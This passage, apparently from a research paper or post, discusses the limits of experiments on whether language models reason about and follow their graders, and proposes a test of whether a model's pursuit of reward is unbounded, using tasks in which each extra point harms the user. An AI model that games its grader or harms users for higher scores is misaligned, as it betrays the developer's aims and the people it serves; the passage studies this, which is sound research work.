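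The results also apply only to the situations tested. A model may reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but not in conversation. Broader training may not remove the tendency, since a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments gets the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims.

None of these experiments measures how much reward a model would pursue. Choosing between loops and list comprehensions, or between a kept and a broken promise, shows which authority the model follows, but not whether it would stop at a passing grade or do increasing harm to other people for ever higher scores. Researchers could test this with the same method, giving one copy of the model documents that describe a grader whose score stops at 1, and another copy documents that describe a grader whose score has no limit. Both copies would then do tasks in which each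 further point does more harm to the user. If they stopped at the same place, their beliefs about the limit would have made no difference. If only the copy that believed in the limit stopped, that would be evidence that the model's interest in reward is unbounded.
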